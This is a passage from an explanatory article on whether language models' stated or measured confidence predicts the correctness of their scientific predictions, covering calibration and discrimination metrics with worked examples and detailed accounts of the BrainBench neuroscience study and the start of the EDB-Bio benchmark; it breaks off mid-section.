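# Whether the stated confidence of large language models predicts the correctness of their scientific predictions

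## What calibration means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text, including much of the scientific literature, to predict how a passage will continue. Researchers have begun to use these models to predict the results of experiments as well as to summarize the literature. They describe an experiment, ask what the result will be, and often ask for a confidence level. For example, a model might predict with 90% confidence that a certain drug will lower the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells.

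A single experiment can't settle whether 90% was a good figure. If the gene's activity rises, this may just be the one time in ten when the prediction fails. To check the figure, someone has to collect many predictions that the same model made at 90% and count how many came true. If about nine in ten did, the figure is accurate. If only six in ten did, it is too high, but it may still be useful. Predictions at 90% could come true more often than predictions at 60%, and a laboratory that can run only five of fifty possible experiments mostly needs to know which five look best.

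There are two properties to check, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between confidence and success rate, and discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

### Recalling an answer and predicting a result

The track record has to come from tasks that require prediction rather than recall. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) opens with the case of gallium, whose density Mendeleev predicted from his periodic table years before anyone had isolated the metal. A model that gives the right density today has only recalled it. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) call recall tasks backward-looking and prediction tasks forward-looking.

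Confidence means something slightly different for exam questions than for predictions of experiments. When the answer is already in a textbook, all the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and a model that had learned more could justifiably give 100%. The result of an experiment that nobody has run also depends on chance, because cells vary and small samples can mislead, so even the best possible forecaster might have good reason to stop at 70%. A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may therefore be badly calibrated on experiments, and it would be a mistake to apply the exam figures to its predictions.

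Tests of prediction must rule out recall, which is difficult when a model may have been trained on the paper that reports the result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) draws 405 questions in physics, chemistry and biology from studies that appeared after 31 March 2025, later than the models' training data, and switches off web search. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) takes a similar approach with 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, and keeps only questions that resolved after 1 October 2025. *Science Prediction Universe* goes further by collecting experiments whose outcomes stay hidden until the model's prediction is final.

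### Four ways to get a confidence

The obvious way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The number or rating that the model writes next to its answer is its stated confidence, which much of the literature calls "verbalized confidence". *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, asks for a figure from 0% to 100%. Sehwag and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 5.

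Confidence can also be measured from token probabilities, without asking the model to state it. A model generates text in short pieces called tokens, assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter B can serve as its confidence in answer B. Sehwag and colleagues chose to ask models for their confidence instead, because a token's probability applies to a fragment of text and may indicate little about the whole claim, and because many commercial services do not provide token probabilities.

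Perplexity measures how improbable a whole passage is under a model. Luo and colleagues gave models two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one real and one with an altered result. They counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice and used the difference in perplexity as its confidence.

Researchers can also measure confidence by asking a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how many answers agree. If eight out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%.

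*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two more methods, which require extra data or access to a model's inner workings. One trains a second model to predict whether the first is right. The other uses a probe, usually a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

Only some of these methods yield probabilities. A difference in perplexity has no upper limit, so a difference of 3 does not imply any particular success rate. It can rank predictions, but it has to be converted to a probability before its calibration can be measured.

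### One set of predictions, several measures

Let $c_i$ be the confidence in prediction $i$, written as a number between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the prediction proved right and 0 if it proved wrong. Calibration is perfect when

$$P(y = 1 \mid c) = c$$

for every value of $c$ that the model uses. Of everything it puts at 0.7, a share of 0.7 is right.

Now take an invented model that has made 100 predictions at only three levels of confidence.

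| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

In all, 64 of the 100 were right, while the average confidence was 74%.

A reliability diagram plots the success rate against the stated confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for 50% lies on the diagonal, and the points for 70% and 90% lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. Points above it would indicate underconfidence. The diagram shows the confidence levels at which calibration errors occur, and every single-number measure loses some of that information.

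Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. If group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ predictions, with success rate $\mathrm{acc}_k$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_k$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\bigr|.$$

For the 100 predictions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

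Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before it averages them:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\bigr)^2}.$$

Phan and colleagues use RMS calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof problems from theoretical computer science, follows them. In the example, the RMS error is √0.013, or about 0.114. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. A model whose confidence was off by 50 points on a fifth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest would also have an ECE of 0.10, but its RMS error would be 0.22. For the same groups, RMS error is always at least as large as ECE, so a benchmark that reports RMS error will tend to look harsher than one that reports ECE.

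The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A right prediction at 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.81, so the squared errors of the 40 predictions at 90% add up to 8.4. Those of the 40 predictions at 70% add up to 10.0, and those of the 20 at 50% add up to 5.0. Dividing the total of 23.4 by the 100 predictions gives a Brier score of 0.234.

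AUROC measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is an easier way to read it. Pick one right prediction and one wrong prediction at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For $n_1$ right and $n_0$ wrong predictions,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

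Pairing each of the 64 right predictions with each of the 36 wrong ones gives 2,304 pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 1,020 of them, the wrong one in 500, and 784 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of (1,020 + 392) / 2,304, or about 0.61. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, so this model's confidence carries only a little information about which predictions are right.

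### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Keep the same 100 predictions and outcomes, and change only the confidences.

| Confidences | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50% (as stated) | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.234 | 0.61 |
| 64% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 75%, 60%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.61 |
| 99%, 98%, 97% | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.346 | 0.61 |

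The constant forecast of 64% is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly better Brier score than the original, but it gives every prediction the same confidence, so it can't help a scientist choose between them. Anyone who compared the two forecasts only on those columns would still prefer the constant one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and therefore report AUROC alongside ECE.

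The last row shows the opposite case. Its figures of 99%, 98% and 97% are far too high as probabilities for these predictions, but they preserve the order exactly, so AUROC does not change. Replacing each stated figure with the observed success rate for predictions given that figure, as in the third row, eliminates the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.221, the best in the table. This correction requires a batch of past predictions with known outcomes, and it helps future predictions only as far as they resemble that batch.

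A standard decomposition of the Brier score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates what the table mixes together:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_k-\mathrm{conf}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, the share of all predictions that are right. The identity is exact when every prediction in a group has the same confidence. Reliability is the squared RMS error, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the base rate. Higher is better, because a forecast that sorts well puts mostly right predictions in some groups and mostly wrong ones in others. The uncertainty term depends only on the set of predictions. With the model's confidences as stated, the score is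 0.013 − 0.0094 + 0.2304 = 0.234. The constant forecast has zero for both of the first two terms, so it scores 0.2304. This is better than the model's score because the model's reliability term is larger than its resolution term.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error (ECE 0.033) because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations tested, it never went above 50%. Agreement among repeated answers had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Agreement was therefore more useful for deciding which answers to trust, despite its larger calibration error.

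A well-calibrated model can still give bad answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show that a confidence measure can score well even if it ignores the answer. They gave each simulated question a difficulty, drew right and wrong answers accordingly, and scored a confidence that reflected only how easy the question was. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it would assign the same confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question. This may be enough for a laboratory that is choosing among fifty different experiments and wants to know which outcomes are easy to predict. But it cannot help a laboratory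 choose between two rival predictions for one experiment, and neither ECE nor AUROC over the whole set would reveal this limitation.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A score can tempt a forecaster to shade the figures. Suppose a forecaster believes that a prediction has probability $q$ of being right and reports $c$. With probability $q$ the cost will be $(1-c)^2$, and otherwise it will be $c^2$. The expected Brier score is

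$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when $c = q$ and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. A scoring rule is proper if no report does better than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse, as is the case here.

The formula also shows how much misreporting a belief worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead adds 0.2², for an expected score of 0.25. Reporting 50% adds the same amount, because the penalty depends on the size of the gap between report and belief, not its direction.

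Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. The absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, for example, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. ECE fails because it does not penalize a forecaster for hiding differences in confidence between predictions. A forecaster who believes 90% for about half of the predictions and 40% for the rest can report 65% for all of them and still expect a calibration error near zero. The Brier score does penalize this, with an expected average of 0.165 for honest reports and a worse 0.2275 for reporting 65% throughout.

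This is why researchers who train models to give better confidence estimates use the Brier score or another proper scoring rule as the reward. However, a proper rule does not guarantee that a model has good probabilities to report.

### What distorts the measures

The model in the example used only three confidence values, so its predictions were easy to group. Real confidences often take many values, and the analyst has to sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In a wide bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Suppose that 14 of the 20 predictions at 50% had come true instead of 10, so that the model was underconfident there. With three separate groups, the ECE would be 0.14. With all the predictions in one bin, the average confidence would be 74% and the success rate 68%, so the ECE would fall to 0.06. Scale Labs, whose public leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam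 ranks models by accuracy and also lists their RMS error, describes a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy. This test is lenient because it is equivalent to putting every prediction in one bin.

Narrow bins contain fewer predictions, so chance can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model made 20 predictions at 50%, its success rate would miss 50% by about nine points on average. On Nel's 300 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability above 90% only 20 times, and 14 of those events happened. A 95% confidence interval around that 70% runs from roughly 48% to 85%. The model is probably overconfident in this range, but the gap could be anywhere from ten points to more than forty.

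The effect of bin choice on ECE varies. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed ECE for one model's published confidences with 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and got 0.133, 0.143, 0.149 and 0.156. Two corrected versions of the confidences kept the same ranks with every number of bins, which is reassuring for comparisons within one study but less so for comparisons between studies. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, increasing the number of bins from 10 to 15 raised the ECE of an internal probe from 0.034 to 0.050 but hardly changed that of stated confidence. The two signals therefore looked about equally calibrated with one number of bins and clearly different with the other.

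Models tend to state their confidence in a handful of round, high numbers, largely because of how they are trained. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a general knowledge test clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, which leaves most equal-width bins empty or nearly empty. Moving a bin boundary slightly can then shift a large block of answers into the next bin, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms depending on whether 10 or 20 bins were used.

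Several remedies are in use:

- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts the answers by confidence and cuts them into bins with equal numbers of answers, 11 bins for 1,000 questions.
- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a procedure that raises the number of bins for as long as the success rate keeps rising from each bin to the next.
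- Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, do without bins and smooth the success rate along the confidence scale.

Equal-sized bins do not solve the problem of round numbers. If 60% of the answers have a stated confidence of exactly 95, several bins will contain only those answers, and any difference in accuracy between these bins is noise. The natural choice is then to use one group per distinct confidence value, as in the worked example.

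A confidence rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, so no success rate can prove it right or wrong. An analyst can still compute AUROC or check whether accuracy rises from one rating to the next. ECE and the Brier score require converting ratings to probabilities, and the result depends on the conversion. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers it rates 5. On those answers, it is perfectly calibrated if 5 means 90%, but ten points overconfident if 5 means 100%.

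Some researchers use "calibrated" to mean discrimination. Sehwag and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its accuracy rises with its rating, and Luo and colleagues call their models calibrated because accuracy rises with the difference in perplexity. Igoe and colleagues ask for real probabilities and distinguish calibration from discrimination. They describe leading models as poorly calibrated, although those models do rank true hypotheses above false ones. "Calibrated" in one abstract and "poorly calibrated" in another therefore largely describe different properties.

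It also has to be clear what the confidence refers to. For a yes-or-no hypothesis, 10% can mean "this is probably false", which is a fairly confident forecast, or "my answer is probably wrong", which would be an odd thing to say about an answer one has just given. Nel's prompt asked for a yes or a no, and then for the confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions. It cannot have answered "yes" to nearly all of them, because only 40% of the events happened and its accuracy was 65%. The likeliest explanation is that it gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, and that its confident "no" answers were then scored as confident "yes" answers. The success rates in its reliability table fit this explanation, because they average out to 40%, the share of events that happened, rather than to its 65% accuracy. Its reported ECE of 0.395,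 the worst of the five models, therefore probably overstates its miscalibration. It was still overconfident, with an average confidence in its own answers of 80%, 15 points above its accuracy.

Errors in a test's answer key make good models look overconfident. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten and states 90% confidence, but a tenth of the official answers are wrong. It will score about 81%, and the nine-point gap between its confidence and its score will come entirely from errors in the key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam item by item and repaired the question, answer or model solution in 1,143 of the 2,500 items. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points on the items with a corrected question or answer, and from 45 to 36 on the full text-only set. Faulty items therefore accounted for a substantial part of the measured error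 on the exam, but most of it remained after the repairs.

The last distortion comes from the base rate, which the designers of a test often fix. A constant forecast at base rate $b$ has a Brier score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 when half of the hypotheses are true and 0.09 when a tenth are. A score of 0.15 would be excellent on the first set and worse than useless on the second. The Brier skill score allows for this by measuring the improvement over the constant forecast:

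$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{b(1-b)}.$$

The 100 predictions get −0.016 as stated and +0.041 after correction.

Calibration error is not adjusted for the base rate, which is the share of hypotheses that are true. Igoe and colleagues built their test so that exactly half of the hypotheses are true, although the underlying data are not evenly split. Suppose that only one such hypothesis in five holds up in ordinary laboratory work. A model that had learned this and gave a typical hypothesis a 20% chance would be right about ordinary work but would look badly underconfident on the test. When Igoe and colleagues told models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly and ranking got worse, so the artificial base rate can explain only part of the miscalibration.

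The selection of questions for Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite effect. Phan and colleagues sent a question to human review only if leading models of the time had failed it, and they note that the low scores are partly by design. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If only the 200 failures are kept, the model shows a calibration gap of 80 points. Models that were not used in the filtering are affected less, but they are still affected, because models tend to find the same questions hard. On the neuroscience abstracts of Luo and colleagues, item difficulty correlated at 0.75 between one model and another, compared with 0.15 between models and human experts. A high calibration error on such an exam does show that a model's confidence failed to reflect how hard the questions were, but it can't be used to estimate how far to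 discount 90% confidence on a question that was not selected because models failed it.

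## Neuroscience: choosing between a real and an altered abstract (BrainBench)

The claim that confident models are more often right about science goes back to a study that Luo and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2024. They built BrainBench, a test of telling the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a copy with a changed result. Fifteen language models did better than human experts, and both groups were right more often when they were more confident. In an earlier preprint, Luo and colleagues wrote that the models "knew when their predictions were likely to be right or wrong". In the journal version, they made the milder claim that confident predictions were more likely to be correct.

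The models are old by now, from four families (Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral) released between November 2022 and September 2023. The researchers computed the models' confidence from perplexity rather than having the models state it, so BrainBench bears on stated confidence only indirectly.

### Two versions of one abstract

Neuroscientists among the paper's co-authors rewrote the results in 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. They had to make the results false while keeping the abstract coherent, changing as little as possible and leaving the background and methods alone. A typical edit reverses the direction of an effect or swaps the roles of two brain regions. One change often requires others, since a later mention of "this decrease" would reveal that an earlier "increases" is false. Luo and colleagues list six changes to abstract 11: three swaps of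 "low" and "high", and one each of "increases" for "decreases", "lower" for "higher" and "OFF" for "ON".

GPT-4 produced another 100 pairs under similar instructions. The main results below come from the 200 pairs that people wrote.

Random guessing would score 50% on this test. Choosing between two abstracts, one of which reports the true result, is a narrower task than forecasting an experiment, which can come out in many ways, including no effect. To use the method on an experiment that nobody has run, a scientist would first have to write an abstract for each possible outcome.

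### From perplexity to confidence

For an abstract $X$ made up of $t$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right\},$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $i$ given everything before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Luo and colleagues ran each version through the model separately, after a short prompt that cast the model as a neuroscientist. The lower perplexity decided the model's choice, and the confidence was the size of the gap:

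$$\text{confidence} = \bigl|\mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{orig}}) - \mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{alt}})\bigr|.$$

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, illustrate the rule with a perplexity of 1.459 for the original abstract and 2.173 for the altered one. The model gave the tokens of the original a geometric mean probability of 0.69, against 0.46 for the altered version. The original therefore counts as the model's choice, which is correct, and the confidence is 2.173 − 1.459 = 0.714. If the perplexities had been swapped, the choice would have been wrong, but the confidence would still have been 0.714.

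Gaps on real items can be much smaller, because the two versions share most of their words. Luo and colleagues plotted the gap token by token for Mistral-7B, with positive values favoring the original. On abstract 11, it stayed between roughly −0.05 and 0.15. The altered version was ahead at the first changed word, but later changes reversed this. Across the whole set, the original was ahead at the first changed word in 71% of pairs and at the end of the abstract in 83%, so most of the signal is present at the first change and the rest of the abstract adds to it.

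To relate confidence to accuracy, the researchers sorted the 200 pairs by the size of the gap, divided them into 20 bins of ten, and calculated the share of correct choices in each bin. They then fitted a straight line to the 20 points.

### Models against experts

The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%, and the models led in each of the five areas of neuroscience that the test covers. The 171 experts had an average of ten years in the field, although 69 were still students. Each judged nine pairs drawn at random, six of them from the set of 200, so many will have faced work outside their specialty. This explains little of the gap, because the experts' accuracy rose only to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues kept just the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the item.

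Model size made little difference to accuracy above seven billion parameters. Luo and colleagues tested six models in both a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat or "instruct" version, trained further to follow requests. The base versions scored two to four points higher. The researchers suspect that conversational training interferes with scientific inference, but they did not test this explanation. The finding matters for stated confidence because people normally ask chat versions for a number. Accuracy still rose with the perplexity gap in all six chat versions.

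The difficulty of items for models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for experts (0.15), while the correlation between two models was 0.75. The researchers measured difficulty by the signed perplexity gap for models and by the share of right answers for people. The figure of 0.15 probably understates the agreement, because each item had only about five human answers, which makes the share of right answers a noisy measure. On the 100 pairs from GPT-4, the correlation was 0.27 between models and experts and 0.83 between models.

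Because models correlate highly with one another, if one favors the wrong version by a wide margin, another is likely to favor it too. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges. The correlation between models and people is low, which is why teams of experts and models can beat either alone.

### What the rising line establishes

Accuracy rose with confidence for the experts and for all 15 models, and again on the GPT-4 pairs. Luo and colleagues found the same positive relationship using logistic regressions on the individual items, which need no bins. This is good evidence of discrimination, meaning that a choice is more likely to be right when the perplexity gap is wide.

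The line depends only on the ranks of the gaps, so multiplying every gap by ten would leave it unchanged. It is therefore not evidence of calibration, although the researchers call the models "well calibrated" based on it.

The strength of the discrimination is harder to judge. Each bin has ten items, so a bin whose true success rate is 80% will miss that figure by about ten points on average through chance alone. The slope over all 20 bins is more reliable than the result for any single bin, so it would be unwise to apply the top bin's 100% success rate to the next prediction.

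A researcher could turn the gap into a probability and then test its calibration. But there are several ways to do this, and they disagree wildly. Take a 300-token abstract with a perplexity of 8.0 in the original version and 8.1 in the altered one, a gap of 0.1 (within the range plotted for abstract 11). Perplexity is an average per token, so the model's probability for the whole original text, relative to the altered text, is

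$$\frac{P(X_{\text{orig}})}{P(X_{\text{alt}})} = \left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{alt}})}{\mathrm{PPL}(X_{\text{orig}})}\right)^{t} = \left(\frac{8.1}{8.0}\right)^{300} \approx 42.$$

If both versions were equally likely beforehand to be the real one, odds of 42 to 1 mean 98% confidence in the original. Perplexities of 20.0 and 20.1 also differ by 0.1, but the same calculation gives 82% confidence. So the gap does not even rank predictions in the same order as the model's own odds would.

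In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) use another conversion when they compare their method with an older one. For two options, the formula is $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$, which turns any gap of 0.1 into about 52%. The same prediction can therefore have a confidence of 98% or 52%, depending on which conversion the analyst chooses after the model has finished.

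The sounder approach is to learn the conversion from results. The main method of Yáñez and colleagues fits a logistic curve to past items to predict the correct version from the gap, then applies the curve to an item left out of the fit to get a real probability. They built the method to combine human and model judgments and scored it on accuracy, so it is still unknown whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

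The experts' confidence ratings have the same limitation. The experts moved a slider from "lower" to "higher", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and nobody told them that 80 should mean an 80% chance of being right. Their ratings do predict correctness to some extent. The regression that Luo and colleagues fitted to them implies a success rate of about 51% at the bottom of the slider and about 73% at the top. The coefficient has only one significant digit, so the implied rate at the top could be anywhere from 63% to 82%.

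### Had the models seen the abstracts before?

If a model had memorized some of the real abstracts, it would assign them low perplexity and choose them correctly, with a wide perplexity gap between the real and altered versions. Memorization would therefore raise accuracy and make accuracy increase with confidence, even if the model could not predict results. Luo and colleagues checked for memorization in several ways.

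One check compares a passage's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program, zlib, can shrink it. A passage that compresses poorly but is easy for a model to predict has probably been in the training data many times. The Gettysburg Address fitted this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, scientific articles from the training set looked much the same as articles from outside it. Luo and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that models store such papers as general patterns. That is possible, but the overlap also means that the check, which can detect a speech repeated all over the internet, apparently can't rule out that a paper was in the training data once.

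Dates provide better evidence. Training data for Galactica, Llama 2 and Falcon ended in July, September and December 2022, respectively, before the journal published any of the abstracts. Mistral's cutoff is unknown. The training data could still have included some results from preprints, especially for papers published early in 2023. If so, the early items should have been easier. Luo and colleagues tested this on the largest Falcon, Llama 2 and Galactica models and found correlations between publication date and difficulty of 0.003, −0.032 and 0.033, respectively, all close to zero.

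In the cleanest check for leakage, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small design from 2019, from scratch on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test items. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and the version with 774 million scored 72%. A model trained without the answers can therefore outscore the experts, though by about nine points rather than the larger models' eighteen. The larger models' size and broader training could explain the difference, as could some leakage, though that is less probable given the dates.

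Besides memorization, the models could have used another shortcut. An altered abstract might read a little oddly, and a model trained to predict text would be good at noticing. To test this, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences that contained a change, and accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they filled the abstracts with sentences from other papers in the same subfield. Odd wording within a sentence therefore can't be the main explanation, and the models must be using the background and methods of the particular study.

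The altered result may still clash with the unaltered parts of the abstract, such as an introduction that hints at the expected result. A model could notice the clash without knowing much about the brain. The editors had instructions to avoid such clues, but the instructions for GPT-4 list contradictions with the conclusion among its frequent past mistakes, so the risk was real at least for the pairs GPT-4 made. The experts could have used the same clues, and they had the advantage of seeing both versions together. Still, part of the models' score may reflect skill at spotting edits, which would not help them predict an experiment with no written result.

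### Models that read backward

Luo, Ramscar and Love tested how much the models' success depends on reading the way people do. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on twenty years of neuroscience papers, once in the normal order and once with every character reversed, so that "cortex" became "xetroc". They tested the backward models on reversed items, using the same perplexity rule. The backward models scored slightly higher than the forward ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The largest models of both kinds scored higher than the experts.

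A backward model processes the conclusion before the results and the results before the methods, so it cannot be reasoning from a study's design to its outcome, as a scientist would. The researchers infer that models of this type learn predictive patterns from any sufficiently structured input, and they warn that good scores are not evidence of human-like processing. This suggests that a model's confidence, measured by the perplexity gap, reflects how well a result fits patterns in the published literature. That confidence should be more reliable for results that resemble earlier ones than for results that overturn them. In the original paper, Luo and colleagues also worry that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts against them, when the prediction may reflect an error or a gap in the literature.

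The equal scores are less surprising than they first look. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text does not depend on the order in which one multiplies it out. For two tokens,

$$P(a)\,P(b \mid a) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b).$$

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that perplexity does not depend on text direction for models that have learned the true probabilities perfectly. Two such models, one trained on forward text and one on backward text, would assign the same perplexity to every abstract, so they would make the same choices with the same perplexity gaps.

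The proof also revealed two mistakes in the backward experiment, which three of the same researchers had run. They had left out the marker that opens a sequence, so the forward and backward models were not scoring exactly the same text. They had also built a separate token vocabulary for the reversed text. In the new study they corrected both mistakes and trained 27 GPT-2 models, covering three sizes, three token orders (forward, backward and a fixed shuffle) and three random starting points. The forward and backward models again did about equally well on BrainBench. The shuffled models could not be tested on it because its items are too short for the fixed shuffle.

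The 2024 experiment found that backward models agreed less than forward models did with experts about which items were hard (correlations of 0.05 and 0.13, respectively). After the corrections, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.12, which is not a reliable difference.

### BrainGPT and later runs

Luo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers and called the result BrainGPT. It reached 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, a gain of three points, or six of the 200 items, over the original Mistral. The significance test that Luo and colleagues report for the gain compares the perplexity of the real abstracts before and after the training. That perplexity would be expected to fall after more training on neuroscience text, even if the model got no better at choosing. Because of this shift, a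 perplexity gap of a given size between the real and altered abstracts may not indicate the same reliability in BrainGPT as in Mistral, so success rates worked out for one model would have to be worked out again for the other.

Luo and colleagues later tested a few more small models. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 70.5% in its base version and 65.5% in its chat version. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 82.5%, which they credit to the quality of its training data. However, Phi-3 came out in April 2024, after all the abstracts had appeared, so its release date can't rule out memorization. The same is true of every current model, because the abstracts have been public since 2023 and the researchers have posted their data online. Testing today's best models on these 200 pairs might measure recall more than prediction, so a fair test would need new abstracts.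 The GPT-2 models retrained in 2025 avoid this problem, but they are tiny and use a design from 2019.

The perplexity method also faces a practical obstacle, because it needs the model's probability for every token of a text that someone else wrote. Luo and colleagues say that all their results, including those on confidence, were possible only because they had access to the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Companies keep the weights of most commercial models private.

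Another way to measure confidence is to show a model both abstracts and ask which is real and how sure it is. Luo and colleagues chose not to do this, citing earlier work in which prompting gave less reliable judgments than the underlying probabilities. They did not try it in their later runs with small models either. BrainBench therefore can't show whether a chat model's "90% sure" would track its accuracy as the perplexity gap does. There is reason to doubt it, since Sehwag and colleagues found roughly the same accuracy at every confidence rating when they asked models to predict experiments in other sciences.

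Asking models for their confidence works on closed models and yields numbers that can be checked. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for probabilities and evaluated those probabilities with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated forecaster that guesses at random.

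## Biological hypotheses: stating a probability as evidence arrives (EDB-Bio)

Igoe and colleagues asked models directly for probabilities about the results of real experiments. In their benchmark, EDB-Bio (EvidenceDeliberationBench-Biology), a model reads a biological hypothesis and some related results, then states how likely the hypothesis is to be true. The results arrive one at a time, so the researchers could also check whether a model changes its estimate by the right amount.

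All nine researchers work at Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company that builds AI agents for drug research. The drugmaker Incyte is adopting the company's agent Kosmos partly to guide experimental design, according to Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery*. Edison therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that a specially trained model helps choose experiments. It has released the data, trained models and code, so outsiders can check the work.

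### One episode

In one episode, the hypothesis is that belumosudil, a drug approved for chronic graft-versus-host disease, lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in HCT15, a line of colorectal cancer cells. A real experiment has tested this, but the model is not given the result. The hypothesis counts as true if the experiment found a statistically significant drop of at least 29% (0.5 on a log₂ scale).

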